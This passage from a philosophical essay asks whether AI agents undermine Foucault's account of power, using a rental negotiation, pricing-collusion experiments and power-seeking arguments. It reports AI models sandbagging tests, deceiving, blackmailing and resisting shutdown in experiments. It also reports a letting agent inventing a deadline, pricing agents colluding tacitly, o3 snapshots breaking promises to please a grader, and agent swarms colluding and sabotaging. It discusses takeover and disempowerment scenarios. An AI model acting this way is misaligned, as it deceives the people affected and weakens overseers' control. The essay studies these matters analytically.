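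The step from unpredictable output to political resistance is even harder to defend. Ayala considers the objection that a tool's resistance to use and people's resistance to power share only a name, and replies that the first is necessary but not sufficient for the second, and becomes political only within a particular power relation. Another objection is that this treats a machine as a person. Ayala answers that resistance doesn't depend on inner states, and that anything counts as resistance if it changes the dominant party's field of action and forces them to adjust. Requiring conscious intention would bring back the sovereign subject that Foucault had displaced.

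The last reply is half right, since Foucault didn't think people had to understand the whole system they were resisting. But although he rejected the idea of a will directing the network from the top, he still thought the people within it had wills of their own. *The Subject and Power* places "the recalcitrance of the will" at the heart of the power relation and describes a struggle in which each side keeps provoking the other. If the landlord wants to sound firm and the agent writes "negotiable", he can lower the sampling temperature without overcoming any opposition, because a random draw isn't a response to provocation.

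Ayala's definition is also too broad. It would include a gardener training a vine along a wall, since the gardener decides where the vine may grow and has to move the wires when it grows somewhere else. Ayala could reply that, unlike the vine, the AI system produces something whose meaning is relevant to the request. That makes the output more useful, but it isn't clear why it makes the output political. Ayala also hopes that humans and machines will resist together, partly through designs that make AI output more random. By that standard, the landlord could make his agent slightly freer by raising its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 2.

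A departure from instructions is a better sign of resistance if it depends on the constraint itself. Suppose the landlord keeps the agent's sampling temperature the same and changes only the instructions. If the agent offers discounts equally often whether he tells it to be fair or to mislead people, the discounts are probably noise. If it offers more discounts when he tells it to mislead people, it is responding to the way he directs it, and Foucault's vocabulary begins to apply. Even then, the agent may be following rules that its developer trained into it. Lazar notes that companies use such refusals to govern their users, so the company may be exercising power over the landlord through the agent, rather than the agent resisting him.

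Later in the paper, Ayala briefly discusses newer forms of machine agency, including "opaque generativity", which refers to communication between AI systems that people can't follow. Ayala's example is Gibberlink, a project in which two AI systems switched from speech to a code made of sounds. Ayala calls the switch spontaneous, but the developers had instructed the systems to switch once they recognised each other as AI.

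"Emergent eversive generativity", from a Latin word for overturning, is a better candidate for resistance because it covers conduct that directly challenges an operator's orders. Ayala mentions models that deliberately did badly on tests to avoid restrictions, and others that used deception or blackmail, or tried to prevent their own shutdown, in controlled experiments. If these reports hold up against worries about role-play and missing controls, the models were responding to what people were trying to do to them, which random sampling doesn't do. Ayala leaves these cases for later work and insists that the main argument doesn't depend on them, though the argument would probably be stronger if it did.

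### Two agents agree a lease

Suppose Marta's agent now mentions that Marta has another viewing at five, and the landlord's agent takes a further £40 off the rent. One action has changed another. Ayala leaves open whether there can be power relations directly between machines. Foucault wouldn't need them to explain this exchange, because the landlord and Marta are exercising power over each other through their agents. That description covers the rent, the lease length and the notice period.

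It works less well if the agents agree to something neither person wanted, such as a monthly inspection that the landlord finds tedious and Marta finds intrusive. The agents are no longer just relaying anyone's wishes, but the clause still affects what Marta can do in her own home. The power relation is again between agents and a person, with more steps in between. If the two agents were merely dividing up some files, "capacity" and "communication" would adequately describe what they did. To find power between them, we would have to treat at least one of them as a free subject, which is as difficult here as it was when the landlord gave the orders.

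### What the arguments about AI strategists need

The argument that AI strategists undermine Foucault's analysis works only if the agents themselves exercise power over people, as the letting agent may do when it invents a deadline. If the agent only relays the landlord's plan, the landlord is the strategist, and Foucault always allowed that individuals make plans. The argument doesn't require agents to resist or to be free subjects, so it could succeed even if Ayala is wrong. Foucault's defenders can't dismiss it simply because he defined power as a relation between persons. That reply would exclude something that plainly directs what people do, and critics could then call his analysis incomplete instead of false.

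For those who think that AI agents merely join the network, the requirement depends on what they mean by a participant. If a participant is any point from which power acts on people, only the relation between the agent and Marta has to be a power relation. If a participant must be able both to submit to power and to exercise it, as Foucault said of individuals, then the landlord's direction of his agent must also be a power relation, and the best evidence for that comes from the behaviour that Ayala set aside. They would have to give up little to accept the relay view. AI agents would be new equipment in the network instead of new participants, and Foucault's account of the network could stay much as it was.

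## The argument that AI strategists break Foucault's analysis

An AI letting agent that invents a deadline exercises a little power over one tenant. To threaten Foucault's analysis, an AI system would have to be the author of patterns that cover a whole society. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Overall strategies lacked authors because no person or group could see and steer the whole.
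2. An AI system could model the whole and run many copies of itself towards one aim.
3. Such a system would be the headquarters that Foucault said not to look for.
4. Foucault's analysis would therefore be false of a society that contained it.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published all of it, and the writers who hold parts of it were mostly concerned with other things. A remark of Foucault's about kings lends some support to step 1. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contributes to step 2 by noting that people can copy and edit artificial systems much more easily than brains. Philosophical work on whether AI agents would pursue power is relevant to step 3.

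Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because a system that could direct a society might never do so. A defender of the argument has to explain why the system would, or why people would let it.

### Why the king had no grand strategy

In the 1977 interview, Jacques-Alain Miller teased Foucault for denying that a strategy has a subject "just at the moment when the strategy appears to have a subject". Foucault partly agreed, and turned to the French monarchy. It was called absolute, he said, but it consisted of scattered islands of power, including territories, hierarchies and kinship networks. The royal administration was strong but rigid, and much escaped its control. Everyone could see who represented power, yet the monarchy could not produce grand strategies that were "at once fine, supple and coherent". Such strategies emerged only with the wider circulation of information in the nineteenth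 century.

On this view, whether grand strategies exist depends on the means available at the time, so whether they have authors may depend on that too. The king seems to have wanted to author a strategy but lacked the means. The Church after the Council of Trent also fits, since it had the means to spread a strategy from the centre.

The nineteenth-century half of the remark is less helpful to the argument. When the means improved, France got strategies without an author rather than a king who could control more. Publishing and exhibitions spread knowledge between towns without collecting it all in one office. AI could either spread knowledge or centralize it. If every school, landlord and ministry has its own agent, AI resembles publishing. But a single system that receives what all those agents learn and can change what they all do would have no nineteenth-century equivalent.

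Strategies may also have lacked authors for reasons that better equipment wouldn't remove. Foucault doubted that a single strategy lay behind the whole network, so an observer who could see everything might see several strategies with different aims. The employers around Mulhouse didn't need anyone to see the whole, because each could correct his own measures. Step 1 is therefore too strong. A lack of means was probably one obstacle to authorship, and AI might remove it, but an author wouldn't necessarily appear as a result.

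### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two attempts to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. For the first, which Anthropic published in September 2026, one researcher worked with dozens of agents for 11 days. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so that any agent could see what was ready to work on.

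The second attempt used 1,000 agents, without that platform or a researcher to steer them. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the first.

This is good evidence that many copies can work towards one aim, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could model a society. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, and a grader checked what they submitted. A theorem also stays the same while a thousand agents work on it, whereas workers who hear of a plan to keep them in town may leave sooner. A society also contains other companies' AI systems, so a system trying to predict the whole society would have to predict rivals about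 as capable as itself, some of which would be trying to predict it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, beginning with the claim that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was low. They thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, and they did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

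The review judged that the models of July 2026 lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. It did not assess whether they could direct a whole society, as Foucault's headquarters would. But a system that could do that could surely also cause a catastrophe, so the judgment counts against the models being able to direct a society.

That judgment could soon be out of date. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that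 no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

Step 2 requires only that an AI system *could* model and steer the whole, not that one can today. Based on evidence from 2026, coordinating the copies looks like the easier part.

### One strategist or a thousand?

The thousand agents all ran the same model, but that doesn't make them a single agent, because copies of a model can have opposite goals. The landlord's agent and Marta's agent may well run on the same model, yet they are two strategists haggling over her rent. Payne's nuclear crisis games also set models against copies of themselves, and there too each side is a separate strategist.

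The criteria for a strategist suggest a way to count strategists. Copies of an agent form one strategist to the extent that they share a goal, pool what they learn about other people's moves and adjust a common plan. Suppose a letting company runs one copy in each of 500 towns, and tenants in Leeds start comparing the discounts they have been offered. If the copies in the other 499 towns also change their offers in response, the company has something close to one large strategist, but if only the Leeds copy reacts, the company has 500 similar small ones.

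By this test, the agents that proved the theorem would have formed a single strategist if they had faced an opponent capable of countermoves. Their unity, like a company's, came from organisation. People had assigned the roles, told the helpers to expect work from the lead and provided the database. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that this organisation matters. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they must deal with one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments with swarms of agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, even though all the agents were versions of Claude.

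Copies might need less organisation, and could coordinate without exchanging messages, if each could predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. But copies also tend to share blind spots, so they are unlikely to correct a mistake that they all make. If they act alike merely because they are alike, the result may be a large, coherent pattern that no agent planned, which is what Foucault said already happens.

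So the number of copies does little by itself to support the argument. For the argument to work, the copies must share a plan, and the agent in charge of it must have a way to find out what is happening in Leeds.

### Would it want to be a headquarters?

Even an AI system that could run a society might have no reason to. Carlsmith gave one of the best-known arguments that advanced AI would seek power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he considered systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

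1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power, with very harmful results.
5. Together, these efforts will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
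6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The word "together" matters for Foucault's analysis because many AI systems could take control away from people without any one of them directing the rest. Carlsmith put less emphasis than some earlier writers on a single actor coming to dominate the world, so his argument could hold even if there were no headquarters.

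Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined the idea behind such arguments, which is that power is useful for almost any goal. Imagine an agent choosing between two positions. From each position $t$, it can bring about certain lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be all the lotteries available from $t$. If $u$ measures how much the agent values each outcome or lottery, a position is worth as much to it as the best lottery it offers:

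$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

In the simplest sense, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Adding lotteries can't make the best available one worse, so the more powerful position is worth at least as much whatever the agent wants. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function $u$ at random, without favouring any outcome, and proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, provided it cares about outcomes at all.

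In most real choices, each position offers something the other lacks. An example based on one of Tarsney's proofs has four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A "push" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| The agent's goal | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the push |
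|---|---|---|
| Avoid one dreaded outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if it dreads one outcome and the push if it wants only one outcome, so neither position simply gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

An important exception is an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That position would be worth almost as much as any position could be, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney expects most such agents to find near-absolute power tempting, unless their other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power is risky, the general usefulness of power may be a poor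 guide to what AI agents will do.

This makes step 3 depend heavily on step 2. The case for expecting an AI system to seize control is strongest if the system already has a good chance of succeeding, so someone who doubts that any system could steer a whole society will find much less reason in this argument to expect one to try.

Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals. Developers choose how to train them, and might give them an aversion to seeking power or goals that make seizing it unattractive.

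Tarsney also uses "power" in a somewhat different sense from Foucault, to mean the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, which is closer to what Foucault called capacity. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza in this sense, but Foucault would have been more interested in how they became so meek.

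An AI system could also want a lot of power without wanting to direct everything. If it were trying to prove theorems, it might want computers, electricity and assurance that nobody would switch it off, but it would have little reason to care how a school schedules its mathematics lessons. To be a headquarters in Foucault's sense, it would have to direct the whole network of power, including the parts that don't affect its goal.

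### Taking control or being given it

An AI system might not have to seize authority if people gave it authority. People argued publicly about this possibility in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps on the basis of human values, and had said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

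Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

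This shows that people who run AI companies consider a handover worth arguing about, not that one will happen. They mostly treat authority as something that humanity has and could keep or give up, which is the view of power that Foucault wanted to get away from. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, gave the most traditional version when he said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

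Foucault's account suggests that power doesn't work like that, so handing over the right to decide would not be enough to create a headquarters. The king of France had many rights, but much still escaped his control. Similarly, an AI system with the legal right to run a health service would still need nurses to follow its instructions and patients to turn up, or other agents that could somehow do without both.

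Castro says Amodei separates the question of whether AI should govern people from whether it should do more of their work, but that the AI industry is finding the two harder to keep apart. Foucault's idea of power helps explain why. The landlord's agent is only letting a flat, but this changes what Marta can do, and for Foucault that is a way of governing her.

The handovers people discuss are also piecemeal. A transport ministry might turn driving over to AI because it causes fewer accidents, and a hospital might do the same with diagnosis because it misses fewer tumours. A centre need not form if such institutions choose different systems, but one could form without anyone intending it if they all come to rely on the same system. That centre would be the product of a strategy without an author. Foucault's analysis would explain how the society acquired this strategist, but might explain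 less of what happened afterwards.

A government or company could also be the strategist, using an AI system to steer a society towards its own ends. This would count just as much against Foucault's claim, because the argument depends on the overall strategies having an author, whether or not that author is a machine.

### What a headquarters would refute

Suppose such a system came to exist and its plan explained the main patterns of power in its society. How much of Foucault's claim would then be false depends on whether he meant it as a definition, a historical generalisation or advice on method.

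**The definition** would be false, but the Church's campaign after Trent had already refuted it. AI would only add a much larger counterexample.

**The historical generalisation** would have a narrower scope. It would still be true that large strategies in modern Western societies had often lacked authors, because no future AI system can have designed nineteenth-century Mulhouse. The generalisation would stop applying at some point after an AI system took over, though probably not at once. Children would still be changing tasks at the sound of a bell for reasons that predated the system. The system would become the author of that pattern only if it began to maintain or change the pattern for its own purposes. Foucault could have accepted this limit fairly easily, since he already thought that grand strategies had been impossible under the absolute monarchy.

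The advice on method would mostly still apply. To find out whether the system directed the society, a researcher would still have to check whether the tactics used in schools, hospitals and letting agencies followed its plan. The plan alone wouldn't prove this, because people might not have followed it, just as they might not obey a royal decree.

One part of Foucault's advice, "Let us not look for the headquarters," would be risky even before such a system existed. It made sense when people were too quick to assume that there was a headquarters, but if an AI system might become one, somebody ought to look for it.

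An AI headquarters would not affect Foucault's claim that people always exercise power with aims, since it would only add aims. It would pose more of a problem for his claim that every strategy needs support from below. French kings relied on local lords, who could deliberately delay carrying out orders. An AI system could put a copy of itself in each of those local positions. Control from above would still depend on local relations between each copy and each tenant or pupil, but the AI system, unlike any king, could supply one side of every relation itself.

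## The argument that AI agents are new points in the same network

An AI headquarters is still hypothetical, but firms already give agents narrower jobs, such as setting prices. The opposing argument starts from agents like these, and concludes that Foucault's analysis gains from them:

1. Foucault always allowed for explicit calculation at the local level.
2. AI agents calculate locally. Each has a goal and a plan, but the plan covers only part of what happens.
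3. When many agents interact with one another and with people, they produce patterns that none of them planned.
4. Foucault's analysis therefore stands, and AI gives it new cases.

Step 1 is hardly in dispute. Step 2 fits the agents of 2026 fairly well, since their plans lasted hours and their goals were small. The argument depends mostly on step 3, a claim about what happens when agents interact. Economists have tested something close to it with programs that set prices. It's an unusually good test because the experimenters can read every instruction the programs received, a more thorough check than anyone can make of the archives of Mulhouse.

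### Programs that learned not to undercut

Two shops that sell similar goods would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other to win customers. If both do, prices fall to the competitive level, where neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. Cartels avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which is usually illegal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could keep prices high without an agreement.

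Their programs used Q-learning, an older kind of machine learning. Such a program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,p)$, each of which says how much profit it can expect in the long run if it charges price $p$ in situation $s$. Here the situation is simply what the firms charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries another at random. After each round it corrects the estimate it used:

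$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,Q(s,p) + \lambda\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The new estimate mixes the old one with the profit $\pi$ just earned plus the program's current best estimate of future profits from the new situation $s'$. $\lambda$ sets how fast the program learns, and $\delta$ sets how much weight future profits get. The formula has no term for a rival or a cartel.

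The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other lowered its own for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. Calvano and colleagues got the same result when they gave the firms different costs or changed the number of firms.

### Measuring the damage

Economists measure how far such programs get with the **profit gain**:

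$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the profit per firm at the competitive price, and $\pi^M$ is what each firm would earn if a monopolist owned them all. A gain of 0 means ordinary competition and a gain of 1 means full monopoly profit.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reused the same market and spelled out its demand formula, so it is possible to work through a case. With two firms, firm 1 sells

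$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units, where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If both firms charge the same price, the results are:

| Price at both firms | Units each firm sells | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.700 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 0.71 |
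| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 1 |

At a price of 1.70, the gain is (30.4 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or about 0.71. The firms would get about 71% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

The same formula shows why punishment works. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.70 earns 32.0, 1.6 more than before. If the rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, each earns 22.3 per round, 8.1 less than before, for as long as the price war lasts. A program that only tracks its own results can learn that undercutting doesn't pay.

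### Language models set prices

Q-learning programs were never very likely to take over pricing in real shops, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. Language models come already trained. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. Each saw the past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

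Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. An August 2026 version of the study reports that the main result also holds with GPT-5.2.

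The agents' plans suggest a reason. Of the 88,419 sentences in them, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. So few sentences would prove little on their own, but Fish and colleagues also reset the market to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and let the market run again. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, therefore contributes to the agents' high prices.

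Agents can settle more than prices in this way. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to supply and ended up dividing the market between them.

This is good support for step 3, because nobody asked for high prices and no third party arranged them. But an agent that writes itself a note about avoiding a price war seems to understand a good part of the arrangement it is in, and with only two firms, each agent's plan might come close to covering the whole pattern. The Q-learning programs are a clearer example of a pattern without an author, since a table of estimates contains no plan for the market. The language models show that participants who can calculate and explain their reasons can still produce an outcome that neither of them directs or could bring about alone, though either could end it.

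A market with two sellers is also very different from a society. The notes don't record which customers give up flying or which small competitors copy the new prices. Those effects would have to come from many more people and agents than the laboratory market includes.

### Losing influence without a plan

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI is hostile and AI improves only gradually.

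Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives people some influence over institutions apart from their votes. If AI systems do more and more of the work at lower cost, a firm that refuses to use them loses business to one that does, and a government that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Each has a good local reason to replace a few more people. But a state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep its citizens productive or content, and companies that no longer need many workers can spend their money on influencing the state. When people lose influence in one institution, it therefore becomes harder to correct the loss in another.

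*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In the pathway it describes, AI first displaces people from paid work, and eventually they can't afford basic needs.

If this is right, it greatly strengthens the network argument, because even the most important shift of power in modern history could lack an author. But the evidence differs in kind from that of the pricing experiments. Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment as a whole, and the account depends on a long chain of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People might notice this process and interrupt it. Kulveit and his co-authors recommend interrupting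 it through measures such as regulation and international coordination, so they don't regard the outcome as fixed.

It is also unclear whether this would be a strategy in Foucault's sense. The employers at Mulhouse wanted workers to stay put, whereas in gradual disempowerment the institutions want revenue, security or market share. People's loss of influence is a side effect that most participants might regret, so it looks more like a traffic jam than a strategy. It could become a strategy later if somebody found a use for a population without influence, much as the police found a use for delinquents. Until then, it lacks the "decipherable" aims that Foucault attributed to anonymous strategies, though it still shows that agents can transform the network without planning to, which is enough for step 3.

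### Aims that nobody chose

The second argument for the network view concerns where agents get their aims. Someone usually chooses the instructions an agent receives, but its more general tendencies may not be anyone's choice.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do the task well, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour.

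*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for reward-seeking by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a capable model might read a statement in its instructions as a test. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

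The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. An earlier snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a snapshot from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over users or developers. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made it more obedient to everyone.

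Højmark and colleagues tested snapshots of o3 without safety training, so their numbers don't apply to the version the public used. But they found a disposition that grew during training and that o3's developers presumably didn't want.

How can a trait spread if nobody rewards it? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer with an equation that biologists already use to describe natural selection. For any trait that one can read off a model's answers,

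$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $T$ is how common the trait is, $s$ records whether an answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. Suppose 40% of a model's answers repeat whatever the user suggested, and one step of training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The trait rises to 48%. The equation doesn't ask why those answers became more likely. If agreement happens to go along with success, it spreads as well.

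Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a hint that suggested an answer, and the reward depended only on being correct. When the hints had been right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. A toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that variety is one such pressure, because a model trained on more varied tasks is more likely to become a reward-seeker. A habit of asking what the grader will reward can help with almost any task, while a trick for one kind of coding problem helps only with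 that kind. In the toy model, variety favours reward-seeking if the habit brings an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* itself describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that a model gets no better at pleasing the grader by getting better at the task.

Developers choose the tasks and the graders, and they can select for traits on purpose, so it would still be too strong to call the resulting traits "nobody's choice". At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations meant to build traits such as truthfulness, fairness and a willingness to accept correction, and studied whether the good behaviour would carry over to other situations. Once researchers have published a side effect, developers who keep training in the same way can foresee it, which puts them in much the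 same position as the French officials who kept sending people to prison after the 1820s.

This second support for Foucault is also weaker than it seems, because an agent can be a strategist wherever its goal came from. An AI headquarters that picked up its goal by accident would still be a headquarters. The training studies do show that tracing a strategy back to an AI strategist may not lead to a person who wanted the result.

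There is also some reason to expect AI agents to have many small aims instead of one large one. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours whatever patterns bring about their own selection, and these needn't add up to a coherent long-term goal. A "motivation" in this sense can be as modest as closing every open bracket. Agents with a jumble of such tendencies would fit fairly well into a network of local tactics.

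### Agents built on the same model

Step 3 refers to many agents, but agents that share a model may be fewer than they appear. If 500 landlords use the same model and it tends to set six o'clock deadlines, tenants all over the country will face them. A critic could say that the model alone produces this pattern, without any interaction between agents.

The worry extends beyond one company's products. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman raised it in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation, he was troubled by an emerging monoculture, because so many developers of open-weight models train them on Claude's output that the models all write like Claude. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how aims could also spread, if one running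 copy of a model took up an ambitious goal by chance and passed it to others through shared memory.

The best reply is that Foucault's account doesn't require tactics to be independent. Employers around Mulhouse copied one another's housing schemes, and this resemblance strengthened a strategy that still had no author. The network argument requires only that nobody planned the whole strategy. Fish and colleagues also found in their pricing experiments that prices stayed high when competing firms used different kinds of pricing agents, so a shared model can't fully explain those prices.

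This reply works for shared habits but not for a shared plan. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes competitors that all rely on one pricing algorithm, which collects information from each of them and sets the pricing rules. The firms can then maximise their joint profit instead of their separate profits, without an express agreement. The article calls such an algorithm a cartel manager. It is a small headquarters for that market, so step 3 is false there even though no firm told another what to charge.

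Like the letting company's copies in 500 towns, the landlords' agents count as one planner only if somebody pools what they learn and adjusts all the deadlines together. To a tenant, agents that only share a habit could easily look the same as agents that share a plan.

### Speed and scale

Another objection is that agents do join the network, but calling them "new points" may understate how much their speed changes it. The employers of Mulhouse adjusted their measures over decades, which gave workers time to leave, complain or organise. The pricing experiments lasted 300 rounds, which would take about ten months for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but five hours for an agent that changes them every minute. The pattern may settle and change again before a customer notices it.

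Foucault's analysis accounts for change better than this suggests. One of his rules of method was to avoid studying only who has power and who lacks it at a single moment. He called relations of power and knowledge "matrices of transformations" and wanted researchers to follow how they change. Rapid change also doesn't mean that a strategy has an author. If anything, it makes an author harder to find, since a person who wanted to steer a thousand fast markets would have to understand them before they changed.

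But the objection is right that speed isn't the only difference. The nineteenth-century channels of communication connected people, who could refuse or get bored. If agents increasingly respond to other agents, more of the adjusting takes place between parties that may not stand in power relations as Foucault defined them. His terms would still describe what happens to the tenant or the customer at the end of the chain, but less and less of how the result came about. So a defender can still conclude that the analysis stands, but should give up the idea that the network merely gets bigger.

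### Could anything count against it?

The last objection is that the network argument fits every outcome and therefore explains none of them. If agents follow separate plans, that counts as a network. If their plans fit together, that counts as an anonymous strategy, and if one of them directs a whole company, that still counts as only a tactic.

Some of what Foucault wrote supports this complaint. He wrote that contradictory statements can belong to the same strategy, and that the same statement can pass unchanged from one strategy to an opposing one. He also asked whether his view made power the "ruse of history", which always wins, and replied that anyone who thought so would be misunderstanding how power depends on resistance. In that reply he answered the charge of fatalism, but he didn't say what evidence would show that he was wrong.

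A better answer is to state the claim so that it can fail. Foucault offered the strategic model as a description of what had happened in Western societies, and a description can be false. If the network argument holds for a given pattern, a search will find local aims and mutual adjustment, but no agent whose plan covers the pattern and controls the adjustments. Calvano's programs might have settled at the competitive price, and then there would have been no pattern to explain. Fish and colleagues might have found that prices rose only when the instructions hinted at collusion. Whoever wrote the instructions would then have been the fairly obvious author of the pattern. The prediction does fail for the cartel manager, and defenders should count that case against their claim instead of redescribing it as one more tactic in a larger network.

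Even stated this way, the claim explains less than the economics does. *The History of Sexuality* offers no way to predict that a price of 1.70 is stable, or that a few words in an instruction will lower it. The incentive to undercut and the risk of retaliation explain both. Foucault's contribution is to direct regulators to how the agents respond to each other, where they will find the punishments that keep prices high. A regulator who searches the agents' instructions for an order to collude will find only a request to maximise profit, and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

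## A test case: the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

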